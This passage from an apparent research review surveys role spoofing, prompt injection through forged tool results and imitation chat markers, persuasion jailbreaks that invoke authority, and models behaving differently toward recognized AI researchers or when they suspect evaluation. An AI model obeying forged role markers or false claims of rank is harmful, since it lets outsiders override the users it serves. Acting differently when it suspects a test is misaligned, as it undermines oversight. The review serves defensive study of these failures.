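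The ratio of Systemness to Userness partly predicted which instruction the model would follow when the system message and the user's message conflicted. On 160 such prompts, the ratio scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while text length scored 0.59. This may help explain why researchers who swapped instructions between the system and user roles often saw no change in the output. If the model represents early text as system text whatever its label, the swap may barely change that representation.

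The effect of an instruction's position varies between models. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions, such as two different ways to write the same field name, and varied only how each instruction was delivered. Across about 1.9 million scored replies, the first instruction was followed 72% to 95% of the time when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. With separate messages, the Qwen 3 models mostly followed the later one, while the two gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's message at the start.

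So an early position does not always confer authority, even if gpt-oss-20b internally represents early text as system text. Laddha and colleagues also found that, in tasks that involved choosing a tool or a place to save a file, models followed an operator's policy less often when it came first in the real system or developer message than when the same words came first in a user message, under a line that called them the operator's policy. This held for every model, with reasoning on or off, and the gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The experiment measured obedience, and a model could identify the source correctly and still disobey it. But the result shows that a genuine role label can influence a model less than a written description of the source.

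### Content cues and structural cues

In the experiments on forged reasoning, style is part of a message's content. The markers around a message also give it a structure. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied these two kinds of cue, content and structure, separately in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. Role spoofing means deliberately making text appear to come from a more trusted role.

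The genuine markers are special tokens that only the application can insert. If an outsider types the same characters into an email, the software breaks them up into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore always find the right role by going back to the most recent genuine marker and reading the role that follows it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can do this with only two layers.

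The same tiny network can also carry out two unsafe rules. One goes by content. It gives each token x the score

ℓ(x) = log( D_u(x) / D_t(x) ),

where D_u(x) is how often the token occurs in users' messages and D_t(x) is how often it occurs in tool output. A positive score points to the user and a negative score to a tool, and the network averages the scores of nearby tokens. The other unsafe rule goes by structure but accepts imitation markers as well as genuine ones. A single setting, η, determines how far imitations count. At η = 0 the network ignores them and identifies every role correctly. At η = 1 it trusts them fully.

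If a conversation contains no imitation markers, the network computes the same numbers at every value of η, so training on such conversations doesn't favor the safe setting over the unsafe one. The content rule also does well on these conversations if user text and tool text differ enough.

To see which cues real models rely on, the team devised a test called "Who Said What". They gave a model a finished conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it exactly once, and asked the model whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

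One version of the test had misleading content. The team merged several consecutive messages from a real conversation into one and asked about words from the middle, whose style matched a different role from the label. The other version had misleading structure. The team filled every message with random web text, so that the content gave no clue to the sender, and inserted imitation markers. They tried several kinds of imitation on each model and reported the most effective.

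The models differed widely. Misleading content almost never fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4, by contrast, made more errors on content than on structure. Few models seemed to use the safe rule. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the apparent trade-off between the two weaknesses. Still, the differences between models are hard to reconcile with the idea that style alone determines who a model thinks wrote a text.

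Edelman and colleagues attribute that idea to Ye's team, which is only partly fair. Ye and colleagues do write that style dominates, but they also found that declared sources and position have an effect, and many of their 212 frames imitated chat markers. They group all of these as cues that an attacker can control. Edelman and colleagues add that the mixture of cues a model relies on varies from model to model, and that the most dangerous message imitates content and structure together.

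Whether a marker is genuine still makes some difference. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues kept the characters of a forged marker the same and changed only whether they were encoded as a true special token or as ordinary text. According to Edelman and colleagues, the attack in that experiment was less effective with ordinary text, but their own tests show that ordinary text is often enough.

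### Forged requests and genuine ones

A model might refuse a hidden command because it would refuse the same request from its real user, not because it recognized where the command came from. Edelman and colleagues controlled for this using AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks for testing agents. For each model, they drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's. In the control runs, the real user asked for the attacker's task after the user's own task was done. In the attack runs, the request was inside a tool result, written to look as if the agent had already replied and the user had then sent a new message.

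| Model | Carried out when the user asked | Carried out when forged in a tool result | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96% |

Claude Opus 5 was no better than Gemini 3 Pro at telling the forged request from a real one (last column). It looks much safer in the middle column because it was more reluctant to do these tasks for anybody. The excess over 100% is within the margin of error.

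The attacker in this experiment had an advantage because the team put the forged text into the tool result without altering any characters. AgentDojo normally wraps tool output in a data format that changes some of them. With that format, the attack on GPT-5.4 still did 87% as well as a genuine request, but the attack on Claude Opus 5 failed. When the team used another common format and again altered the special characters, the attack did 83% as well as a genuine request on GPT-5.4 and 84% as well on Claude Opus 5. The way an application packages its tool output can therefore greatly affect whether the attack works, though the protection may depend on which format the developer chooses.

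In a second set of tasks, the team drew the user's and the attacker's requests from the same pool, so that neither looked more suspicious. The attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. That model's partial resistance did not extend to AgentDojo, where it did as badly as most.

### Curing one weakness and leaving the other

Developers already train their models on examples of prompt injection. Edelman and colleagues studied what models might learn from this by training a small transformer from scratch in three stages. Its "conversations" were strings of random tokens, with user messages drawn from one distribution and tool messages from another. The correct reply to a user differed from the correct reply to a tool, so the network's reply showed which role it had assigned to the preceding message.

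In the first stage, 90% of the training text had no markers, and 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens, much as web pages contain plays and chat logs. The second stage used clean conversations with true special tokens. By the end, the network answered clean conversations almost perfectly and ignored imitation markers, but a tool message with user-like content fooled it. Its attention, a measure of which earlier tokens it draws on, went almost entirely to the content of nearby messages.

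The third stage added messages whose content imitated another role, together with the correct replies. The network learned to resist these messages by shifting its attention to role words at the start of messages, but it did not distinguish genuine markers from imitations. Messages that forged only the structure, which had failed before, now worked. Messages that forged both content and structure had worked before this training and remained almost as effective after it.

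The toy network shows that this can happen, and the outcome probably depends on how its designers mixed the first stage. There is also evidence from Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized open model. Before any extra training, it answered "Who Said What" wrongly every time under either kind of attack, misleading content or imitation markers. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy to 100% on new attacks of that kind and 36% on most kinds of imitation marker, but left it at 0% on imitations of its own markers. Training against imitation markers raised its accuracy to 100% on those but left it at 0% on misleading content. A developer who tested either version only on the kind of attack used in its training would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

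### Do the probes show a cause?

The cues' effect on behavior is well established, because behavior changed when experimenters changed the cues. The claim that they work by changing the role a model assigns to the text is less certain, because it rests on the probes, and a probe can predict an outcome without measuring its cause.

That comparison comes from Mogford, a professional AI security tester who repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card and found effects in the same direction. Mogford then tried steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states without changing the text. If the probe measures the quantity the model acts on, increasing CoTness should make a weak forgery succeed.

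This does not settle the matter against Ye's team, though it seemed to at first. With CoTness at about 0.93 in both cases, reworded forgeries succeeded 25% of the time and original ones 75%. But Mogford also tested the method itself by steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks, and that barely changed the results either. Because the method was too weak to change the outcome even along that direction, it can't rule out an effect of CoTness. Copying whole stretches of hidden states from the reworded version into the original did cut success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had as much effect.

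Mogford withdrew the negative conclusion and left the question open. Two observations still count somewhat against the probe. About 95% of the internal difference between original and reworded forgeries lies outside the directions the probe measures, and among forgeries in the same style, the probe no longer predicts which will succeed. All of this evidence comes from 16 harmful questions put to one model.

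In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe reads a by-product of the model's internal sense of role and does not locate the sense itself. The causal argument relies instead on the test with 212 frames. Economists would call the frame an instrument, something that shifts the suspected cause and affects the result only through that cause. Success cannot have raised Userness, because the team measured Userness first. Any hidden third factor would have to change when a genuine label changes, respond to false statements about the source, and make the model comply. charlescye argues that such a factor would be the model's sense of role, or part of it.

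The weak point is the assumption that the frame affects the result only through the model's sense of role. A frame that presents the command as an entry in a data file might also make the command look like something to record, or make it less noticeable. In the team's own regression, a frame that named the user raised the chance of success even after they controlled for Userness. Either the frame also affects the result in some other way or the probe measures the sense of role imperfectly, and the published figures fit both explanations.

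Work on a related question suggests that a failed steering attempt proves little. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) could predict from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, with 97% accuracy, whether it would follow the system's instruction or the user's. On a smaller set of four conflicts, steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised obedience to the system only from 13% to 16%. Steering along a different direction, the average of four separate probes, raised it to 53%. The best direction for reading the signal was therefore a poor one for changing it. One would expect this pattern if Ye's probes measured something real that their own directions could not control.

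Outside research supports the prediction, though it doesn't establish the cause. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, adapted the role probes to two other open models and tested how well the probes could tell injected text from harmless text. On both models, the probes detected successful attacks better than failed ones. The gap was large on a Qwen model (0.82 against 0.63, where 0.5 is chance) and slight on a Gemma model (0.80 against 0.76). A detector that only recognized the look of an attack would have no obvious reason to do better on the attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey measured how far the text resembled system text rather than user text, so their results confirm the general idea but not the original measurement.

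The evidence for a causal role is fairly good when an attacker declares a false source. It is weaker for forged reasoning, because the rewriting changed too many things at once.

### Larger and newer models

Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, because probing requires access to hidden states, which the makers of closed models do not give to outsiders. The experiments on position and on declared sources used only the smallest of the four. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the hidden states of a leading closed model show the same pattern.

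A model's size may affect how much weight it gives the system message. Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured how much more often models obeyed an instruction in the system message than the same instruction from the user. Among three Gemma 4 models, the smallest showed no increase, the middle one showed an increase of 19 percentage points, and the largest showed an increase of 45. Of the eight models in the study, three obeyed the system message more often, two showed no difference, and three (two Llama models and a Qwen) obeyed it less often. Open models vary so much that an average over four of them is unlikely to predict how a fifth will behave.

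The behavior, at least, has appeared well outside the probed group. Among models of late 2025, forged reasoning worked 17% to 52% of the time on OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models and 74% to 92% of the time on three open models from other companies. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist this attack, apparently because they have learned to doubt text that looks like their own reasoning, not because they read the label correctly. If so, monitoring a model's reasoning would become less informative, because a model that distrusts its own reasoning may act on something other than what it has written down.

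Edelman and colleagues' October 2026 results fit this account. They tested much newer closed models, presumably trained heavily against injections, and a forgery that combined content and structure still passed as the user's text most of the time. Their tests recorded only the models' actions and outputs, so they cannot show whether the internal error is the same one probes found in smaller models.

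None of this work measures whether a model mistakes a user for someone more important. A role probe can learn only roles that have labels, and no template has a label for staff.

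## Do models defer to claimed rank and expertise?

Role labels don't mark a speaker's status, so researchers measure how claims of rank and expertise affect a model's behavior. They keep a request fixed, change the title or reputation of the person making it, and count how often the answer changes. Psychologists did this with people first. In a 1966 experiment, nurses followed improper medical orders more often when a phone caller claimed to be a physician.

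A person's title can be a reason to believe what they say, follow their instructions, or give them something restricted. A doctor's word is good evidence about a dose, but it does not show that the doctor may read a particular patient's file. The experiments on language models cover all three kinds of deference, and a model that defers in one way may not defer in the others.

### An expert's endorsement

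*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The research team included Robert Cialdini, the psychologist whose books made these techniques well known. In 28,000 conversations, a user asked for something the model was supposed to refuse, either an insult or a way to synthesize lidocaine, a local anesthetic. For each technique and request, the researchers wrote one version that used the technique and a control version of similar length and tone, and ran each version 1,000 times.

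In the authority test, the user reported a conversation with someone who had promised that the model would help. That person was either Andrew Ng, introduced as a world-famous AI developer, or Jim Smith, described as knowing nothing about AI. The first column of figures below comes from the control for a different technique, in which the user made the request with no preamble.

| Request | Nobody vouches for it | An unknown man vouches for it | A famous developer vouches for it |
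|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 18.8% | 31.9% | 72.4% |
| Lidocaine synthesis | 0.7% | 4.7% | 95.2% |

Meincke and colleagues' lab reports on its website that invoking authority made the model 65% more likely to comply. This understates their finding, because average compliance rose by about 65 percentage points, from 18% to 84%.

The user in this experiment claimed no rank, but passed on an assurance from a man who they said had given it. The model could not check this, and the man had no say over OpenAI's rules in any case. Under a principal hierarchy, the assurance has only the authority of the user who typed it.

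GPT-4o mini's refusals were also unstable. In the control versions of the lidocaine request, compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on which harmless remarks came first. It was highest after remarks that praised humans over other animals. When the team added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of the seven techniques fell from 39 percentage points to 28. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the techniques raised compliance in only about half of the conversations. In the rest, the model tended to either comply or refuse no matter what the user said.

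The same group has since tested newer models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026). They ran 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which reason before they answer. The requests concerned six regulated substances. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% across all seven techniques, and from 25% to 35% in the authority condition.

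Part of the drop from 65 points to 10 must come from a change of method. In the new authority condition, the team asked the model to imagine being a chemistry student questioned by either Marie Curie or a stranger standing beside her. Nobody could mistake this for a real claim about who was typing. The team also chose substances that the models explained only some of the time, which left room for persuasion, so the results provide little evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

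Family ties were a stronger cue than authority. When the person asking was the imaginary student's sister, compliance rose from 23% to 45%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance rose from 6% to 66% for one steroid. Being someone's sister doesn't imply any knowledge of chemistry, so a model that yields to her is responding to something broader than expertise.

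### Job titles and role labels

A title might matter more to a model than the role labels that are supposed to settle conflicts between instructions. Geng, Li and colleagues tested this in *Control Illusion* (2026; preprint 2025). They gave six models from 2024 simple writing tasks, each with two incompatible instructions about format, such as English or French, capitals or lower case, or more than 300 words or fewer than 50. A program could check which instruction the model had followed.

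When an instruction in the system message conflicted with one in the user's message, models followed only the system message in 10% to 46% of replies on average. They followed the same instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict.

The team then put both instructions into a single user message and attributed them to people or sources of different standing. One pair set a chief executive against an intern, another a paper in the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, and a third a large majority of experts against a minority. The score is the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked instruction, out of those that followed exactly one:

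score = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here R₁ is how often the model followed only the higher-ranked instruction, and R₂ how often it followed only the other.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

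Every social cue scored higher than the role labels. Geng and colleagues conclude that hierarchies learned from human text influence models more than the separation of system and user messages does.

The figures support a narrower conclusion. The team swapped which instruction came from the chief executive and which came first, so a model that ignored titles would score about 50%. Qwen's 54% therefore shows little deference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern about twice as often as the chief executive. Only consensus moved all three models in the expected direction. The role labels look so weak by comparison partly because two of the models strongly favored the user's message, which came later and contained the task. Laddha and colleagues found that position alone can have a large effect.

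Deference is not a fault in this test either. Both instructions came from the same user, so they had equal authority, and choosing French caused no harm. A human assistant who received contradictory requests from a chief executive and an intern would probably follow the chief executive's too.

### Superiors, colleagues and clients

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) presented *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July. They cast pairs of agents as superior and subordinate in 14 relationships, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous-chef, or bishop and priest, and gave each agent a short biography. In 96.5% of cases, human judges agreed that one agent outranked the other.

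In the persuasion test, one agent tried to talk the other out of an opinion, starting with arguments from an existing collection of persuasive dialogues. In the safety test, one agent made a request from a list of requests that models should refuse, some as mild as asking for a dirty joke. The team ran each test with the superior speaking first and again with the subordinate first, and GPT-5 judged the outcomes. Human annotators agreed with its judgments about four times in five.

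| Model | Persuaded by a subordinate | Persuaded by a superior | Complied with a subordinate | Complied with a superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

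The superior did better in every row, by 2 to 6 points in persuasion and 2 to 4 points in unsafe requests. These gaps were usually widest in the first few turns and then narrowed a little. They are far smaller than the gaps GPT-4o mini showed for a famous name.

Vijjini and colleagues report that larger models showed less deference. Their evidence is clear enough for persuasion but mixed for unsafe requests, where the gap for Llama 3.1 70B was 2.1 points in one comparison and 1.1 in another, against 2.0 for the 8B model.

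The team sees a trade-off between realism and safety. A simulated teacher who talks to a principal exactly as to a pupil is unconvincing, and a tutor or mediator with no sense of hierarchy may lose people's trust. But Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reports the team's concern that a system that handles human hierarchies realistically may also reproduce the dangers of deference.

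The team tried to remove the bias by describing it in the prompt and telling the agents not to show it. GPT-5's rate of unsafe compliance fell to 0.2% with subordinates and 0.3% with superiors. But the rate at which they persuaded it also fell, to 1.6% and 1.8%, so the instruction seems to have made GPT-5 stubborn in general rather than indifferent to rank. The smaller open models changed much less.

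An agent told to play a nurse talking to a doctor may also defer because it is acting as a nurse would. The results therefore apply better to simulated workplaces than to an assistant whose user claims a title. The listener's rank also changed whenever the speaker's did, so either change could have produced the gap.

In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (2026) kept the listener's position fixed and tested nine models current in November 2026. Each model acted as the assistant to a senior associate on the audit of a fictional manufacturer and estimated an amount, such as how much customers would fail to pay. For that amount, management had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected $1,950,000. Management gave two reasons for its lower figure, but documents supported only one, so the right answer was $1,400,000, halfway between the two figures.

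After the model gave its estimate, it received a message from the engagement partner (who runs the audit), a fellow associate, or the client's chief financial officer. The sender said the estimate was too high or too low and asked the model to reconsider, but offered no evidence. A control message only asked the model to confirm or revise its figure. Wang analyzed the 371 of 432 runs in which the first estimate was correct.

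The chief financial officer got the estimate lowered in 2 of 371 runs. A lower figure would have made the client's profits look better, and under auditing standards, a client's opinion is not evidence. The six models from OpenAI and Anthropic also rarely lowered the estimate for the partner or the colleague, doing so in 10 of 538 runs. When asked for a higher, more cautious figure, these models hardly moved for the chief financial officer, but they agreed with the partner in 25% of runs and the colleague in 19%, compared with 4% under the control message.

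Among the leading models, the partner's rank added about 6 points over a colleague's word, and the chief financial officer's grander title added nothing. The speaker's role in the audit was what mattered. But individual models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of runs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 50%.

Two of the three open models deferred to rank much more clearly. Gemma 4 31B lowered a correct estimate in all 38 runs for the partner but in only about a tenth for the colleague. Qwen3.8 27B did so in 90% of runs for the partner and 35% for the colleague.

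Wang then had the partner or the chief financial officer add a hint about the associate's career. Human auditors mostly move toward the client's position when their career or pay depends on it, but the models became less compliant. They gave way in 52 of 1,484 runs with a hint, compared with 194 of 1,484 with an irrelevant remark of the same length. When the client hinted at a job, most models referred the matter to someone senior. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models referred it in 72% of runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

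In all of these runs, the model had no reason to doubt who had sent the message. The experiment therefore measures how much a partner's message influences the model once the model accepts that the partner sent it. An impostor who could pass as the partner would have the same influence, which is slight with Claude Opus 5.5 and nearly total with Gemma.

### Learned from people or trained to please?

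Meincke and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might defer to a title. Human writing contains many passages in which someone cites a credential and someone else complies, so a credential makes a compliant continuation more likely. In later training, people reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which may teach a model to give in to social pressure of any kind.

These explanations predict different behavior. A model that had only learned to please would yield to whoever pressed it, largely regardless of that person's standing. If the model had learned deference from human text, it should yield more to people of higher standing, even when the authority is someone other than the user.

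Several experiments found that models defer more to sources with greater claimed expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), models answered questions after seeing an endorsement of one of the answers. Correct endorsements raised accuracy, and incorrect ones lowered it, by about 2 percentage points when the endorser had the least expertise and 36 when the endorser had the most. The models also became more confident in the errors that highly expert endorsers led them to make.

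*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found the same pattern in three small open models answering medical questions, though nobody had told the models how to rank the people giving hints. In one late layer, the internal trace of the correct answer weakened as the authority behind the wrong answer increased. Letting the models reason step by step only partly restored it.

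Models that defer more to higher claimed rank are not agreeing indiscriminately, but the people who rate their answers might reward deference to experts in particular. Evidence that deference to authority and general agreeableness are separate inside the model is therefore more useful. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, attached a note from a supposedly verified source to a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers. The researchers then had a user assert the same wrong answer to the same question. By altering the models' internal activity, they could suppress deference to the source more than agreement with the user.

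They also used trivia questions to isolate a direction associated with authority in the models' hidden states, then removed it. Deference to wrong sources fell by tens of percentage points in four of five model families, with no detectable loss on two tests of knowledge and mathematics. Training a model to stop flattering its users may thus leave its deference to authoritative sources largely intact.

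The stage of training that produces the deference is harder to identify. Vijjini and colleagues compared two versions each of Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B. One version of each model had learned from example conversations, and the other had also learned from preferences between pairs of answers, the stage most often blamed for agreeableness. Superiors' advantage in persuasion hardly changed, from 3.4 to 3.8 points in Mistral and from 2.7 to 2.9 in OLMo. The team infers that deference comes mainly from the first training on human text. But example conversations show an obliging assistant and could also have taught deference, and the team did not test a base model, which has had only the first training. The comparison is evidence against preference training as the main source, but it does not separate the effects of the two earlier stages.

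Wang's audit results don't fit a simple version of either explanation. A sycophantic model would have lowered its estimate for the client, and a model that copied human auditors would often have done the same, because client pressure sways them up to a point. The models instead behaved much as the profession's written rules require, and differed from one another where the rules leave room for judgment. Those rules are also human text, so a model can learn from the same body of writing that people defer to their superiors and that auditors must not defer to their clients. Wang does not claim to know why the models behaved this way, but this would explain why a title can strongly influence a model in one setting and have no effect in another.

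### Whether to believe a stated profession

Ignoring every title that a model cannot check would be a poor remedy, because most people who mention their job to a chatbot have no reason to lie about it. If a nurse asks about the maximum dose of a drug and the model refuses or replies with a leaflet for patients, it has failed the nurse and perhaps a patient as well. The nurse has little way to prove the claim, since any proof would be more text that the model cannot check. Expertise is also evidence about facts, as the gains from correct endorsements show, and auditing standards treat a partner's review comment as a legitimate contribution to the work.

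A simple calculation shows when belief is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that the claim is true, B the benefit of a full answer to someone who told the truth, and H the harm of giving it to someone who lied. The model should answer when

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > H / B.

If 95% of people who say they are nurses are telling the truth, the left side is 19, so the full answer is worthwhile unless the harm from a liar is more than 19 times the benefit to a nurse. A question about doses that any pharmacist would answer passes this test easily. A request for help with a lethal pathogen would fail it even if 99.9% of the people asking were honest. A stated profession should therefore matter only between these extremes, where an answer is useful to a professional and moderately risky to give to anyone else.

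The main objection to believing such claims is that p, the share of claimants who are honest, can change. If 1,000 nurses and 50 impostors say they are nurses, about 95% of claimants are honest. If word spreads that the claim gets better answers and another 950 outsiders start to make it, the share falls to 50%. A claim stays reliable only while people have little to gain by making it falsely. None of the experiments on titles measured how often people lie about their work, or how quickly they start lying once it gets them better answers.

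By the same calculation, the Larkspur assistant should not release the discount table to a user who adds that they manage the support team. B is small because a real manager can look up the table internally, and H is larger because an outsider could use the table against the provider in the next negotiation.

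## Do models treat people they take for insiders differently?

A model can learn about its user without the user making any claim. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts the user's account email address into the model's context. OpenClaw, another agent, asks for the user's name during setup. A model can also find a name in the files it works on, or guess one from the way a person writes. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) call the ability to make and use such inferences "user awareness." They tested whether it changes a model's behavior on tasks where the user's identity should make no difference.

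### The same questions from 280 users

The team wrote 280 user identities in four groups of 70.

| Group | Who is in it | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Famous AI people | Real figures, 23 of them safety or alignment researchers | To test recognition |
| Unknown AI people | Invented people with the same employers as the first group | To separate the employer from the name |
| Famous people outside AI | Actors, athletes, singers and others | To test fame alone |
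| General population | Synthetic profiles of ordinary Americans | To serve as the baseline |

The researchers reproduced a Claude Code session for each identity. The user's email address appeared in the context, the working folder had the user's name, and a memory file recorded the name with an employer or occupation. The user's messages contained no clues to their identity. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about its user, the model recalled specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous people.

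Every identity then went through the same four tasks, with about 100 items in each version of a task. In the first, the model chose an action in a dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who is not on the approved list. It then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the second, it estimated its chance of solving a very hard exam question but did not attempt the question. In the third, it graded an assistant's answer from 1 to 10.

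The fourth task consisted of borderline requests, which sound harmful but often have a harmless purpose. One asks how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each reply refused, whether it gave the user what they asked for, and whether it showed suspicion, without seeing who the user was. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the other three tasks. The team reported each result as a shift, which is the average for an identity minus the average for the general population.

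### Small averages and large exceptions

With famous AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its own choices, and it rated its chances on hard questions 1.5 points lower. It graded answers 0.11 points lower and reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. These average differences are small but too consistent to be chance.

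Unknown people who work in AI produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect and the name adds to it. Fame alone does not seem to matter. When the team repeated the dilemmas with reasoning switched off, celebrities outside AI raised Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points.

On average, Claude refused famous people in AI about as often as anyone else, but it treated some of them very differently. Its confidence on the dilemmas fell by 5 points with Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, nearly eight standard deviations from the general-population average. On borderline requests, Claude showed suspicion toward Askell 7.3 points less often than toward an ordinary user and gave real help 8.1 points more often. With the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of language models, it showed suspicion 14 points more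 often and gave real help 13 points less often.

Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by shift size, and eight of the top ten were among the 23 safety and alignment researchers. They stress that the shifts describe how a model responds to a name and are not evidence about the person. They also doubt that any company deliberately trained its models to behave this way.

These figures come from tasks where the team expected an effect. Some more objective tasks, such as judging whether transcripts contained cheating, showed no effect in a small pilot, and the team did not run them at full scale. The average effect across everything people ask Claude to do would probably be even smaller.

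None of the four tasks offered anything reserved for staff. Ordinary users may send borderline requests too, and they often get answers. A model that is less suspicious of Askell is giving one user more benefit of the doubt, but no special privileges. The study does not show that Claude would give a recognized researcher a confidential document.

### A published address and a constructed one

For most of the 70 famous AI people, the researchers tried two email addresses. One was an address the person had published, which the researchers found for 59 of them. They constructed the other from the person's name and current employer. Most of the published addresses did not belong to the current employer, so the constructed ones would probably look more official to a reader who knew nothing about the person.

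Askell's published address nevertheless reduced suspicion by 11 points, and the constructed one by only 3.3. The memory file gave the name and employer in both cases, so the published address added no information about who the user was supposed to be, and anyone could have looked it up. A likely explanation is that the address appears beside Askell's name in Claude's training data, which makes the whole identity more familiar.

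The contrast is suggestive but uncertain. The team estimates that an average over about 100 borderline requests has a random error of about 2.8 points. The gap of 7.7 points between the two addresses is about twice its random error of 4.0 points (2.8 × √2), and the example comes from the person with the largest overall shift. With random error removed, the person-to-person spread in Claude's suspicion was no larger for published addresses (3.4 points) than for constructed ones (3.7 points).

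### Being recognized and stating expertise

A simpler way to appear to be an insider is to have a relevant job. The team took 32 invented employees of leading AI companies and changed only the sentence about their work in the memory file. In one version, the person worked on routing requests between servers, in another on tests of reasoning and coding, and in a third on looking for misaligned behavior in deployed Claude assistants.

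The third description lowered Claude's confidence on the dilemmas by 3.8 points, more than the average famous researcher did. It also left far more trace in the model's reasoning. For some of these invented employees, Claude's reasoning raised the possibility of an evaluation in 48% of responses and discussed the user's identity in 25%. In the main experiment such remarks were rare. A second model checked 14,066 trials, drawn from the identities with the most extreme shifts, and found a mention of the user's identity in 0.84% and of a possible test in 1.5%. (For Claude Sonnet, outsiders see only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit some mentions.)

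With reasoning switched off, the shift from stated expertise fell to 1.7 points, 45% of its original size, while the shift from famous names kept 80% to 83% of its size. Claude seems to respond to a job description largely by reasoning about it, for instance by concluding that a person who studies its behavior may be studying it now. Its response to a familiar name depends much less on its written reasoning. Someone monitoring a model's reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the influence of a stated job, but little chance of noticing that of a name.

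### Other models

Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with four invented users on 24 models from six families, this time stating the user's identity in a plain system prompt. Confidence on the dilemmas was lower with Askell in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Grades were lower in 21 or 22 models, depending on how the team presented the answer, and the drop was significant in about half. No model showed a significant change in the opposite direction.

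Newer models did not show consistently larger or smaller shifts, but most of them mentioned the user's identity less often in their reasoning. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models in the study. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

The people who produce the largest shifts also differ between models. The team ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran writer on the dangers of AI, produced the largest shift and Askell ranked 45th. An invented person with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, produced the second largest. GLM-5.2 cannot have recognized an invented person, so the employer's name or chance must account for some of the largest shifts.

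### Does knowing the right words help by itself?

In all of these experiments, software gave the model information about who the user was. The Larkspur user has supplied only a project name, two quoted sentences and a complaint worded like an engineer's, without a name, address or job. For these details to raise the user's standing, the model would have to infer what kind of person the user is and then treat that kind of person differently.

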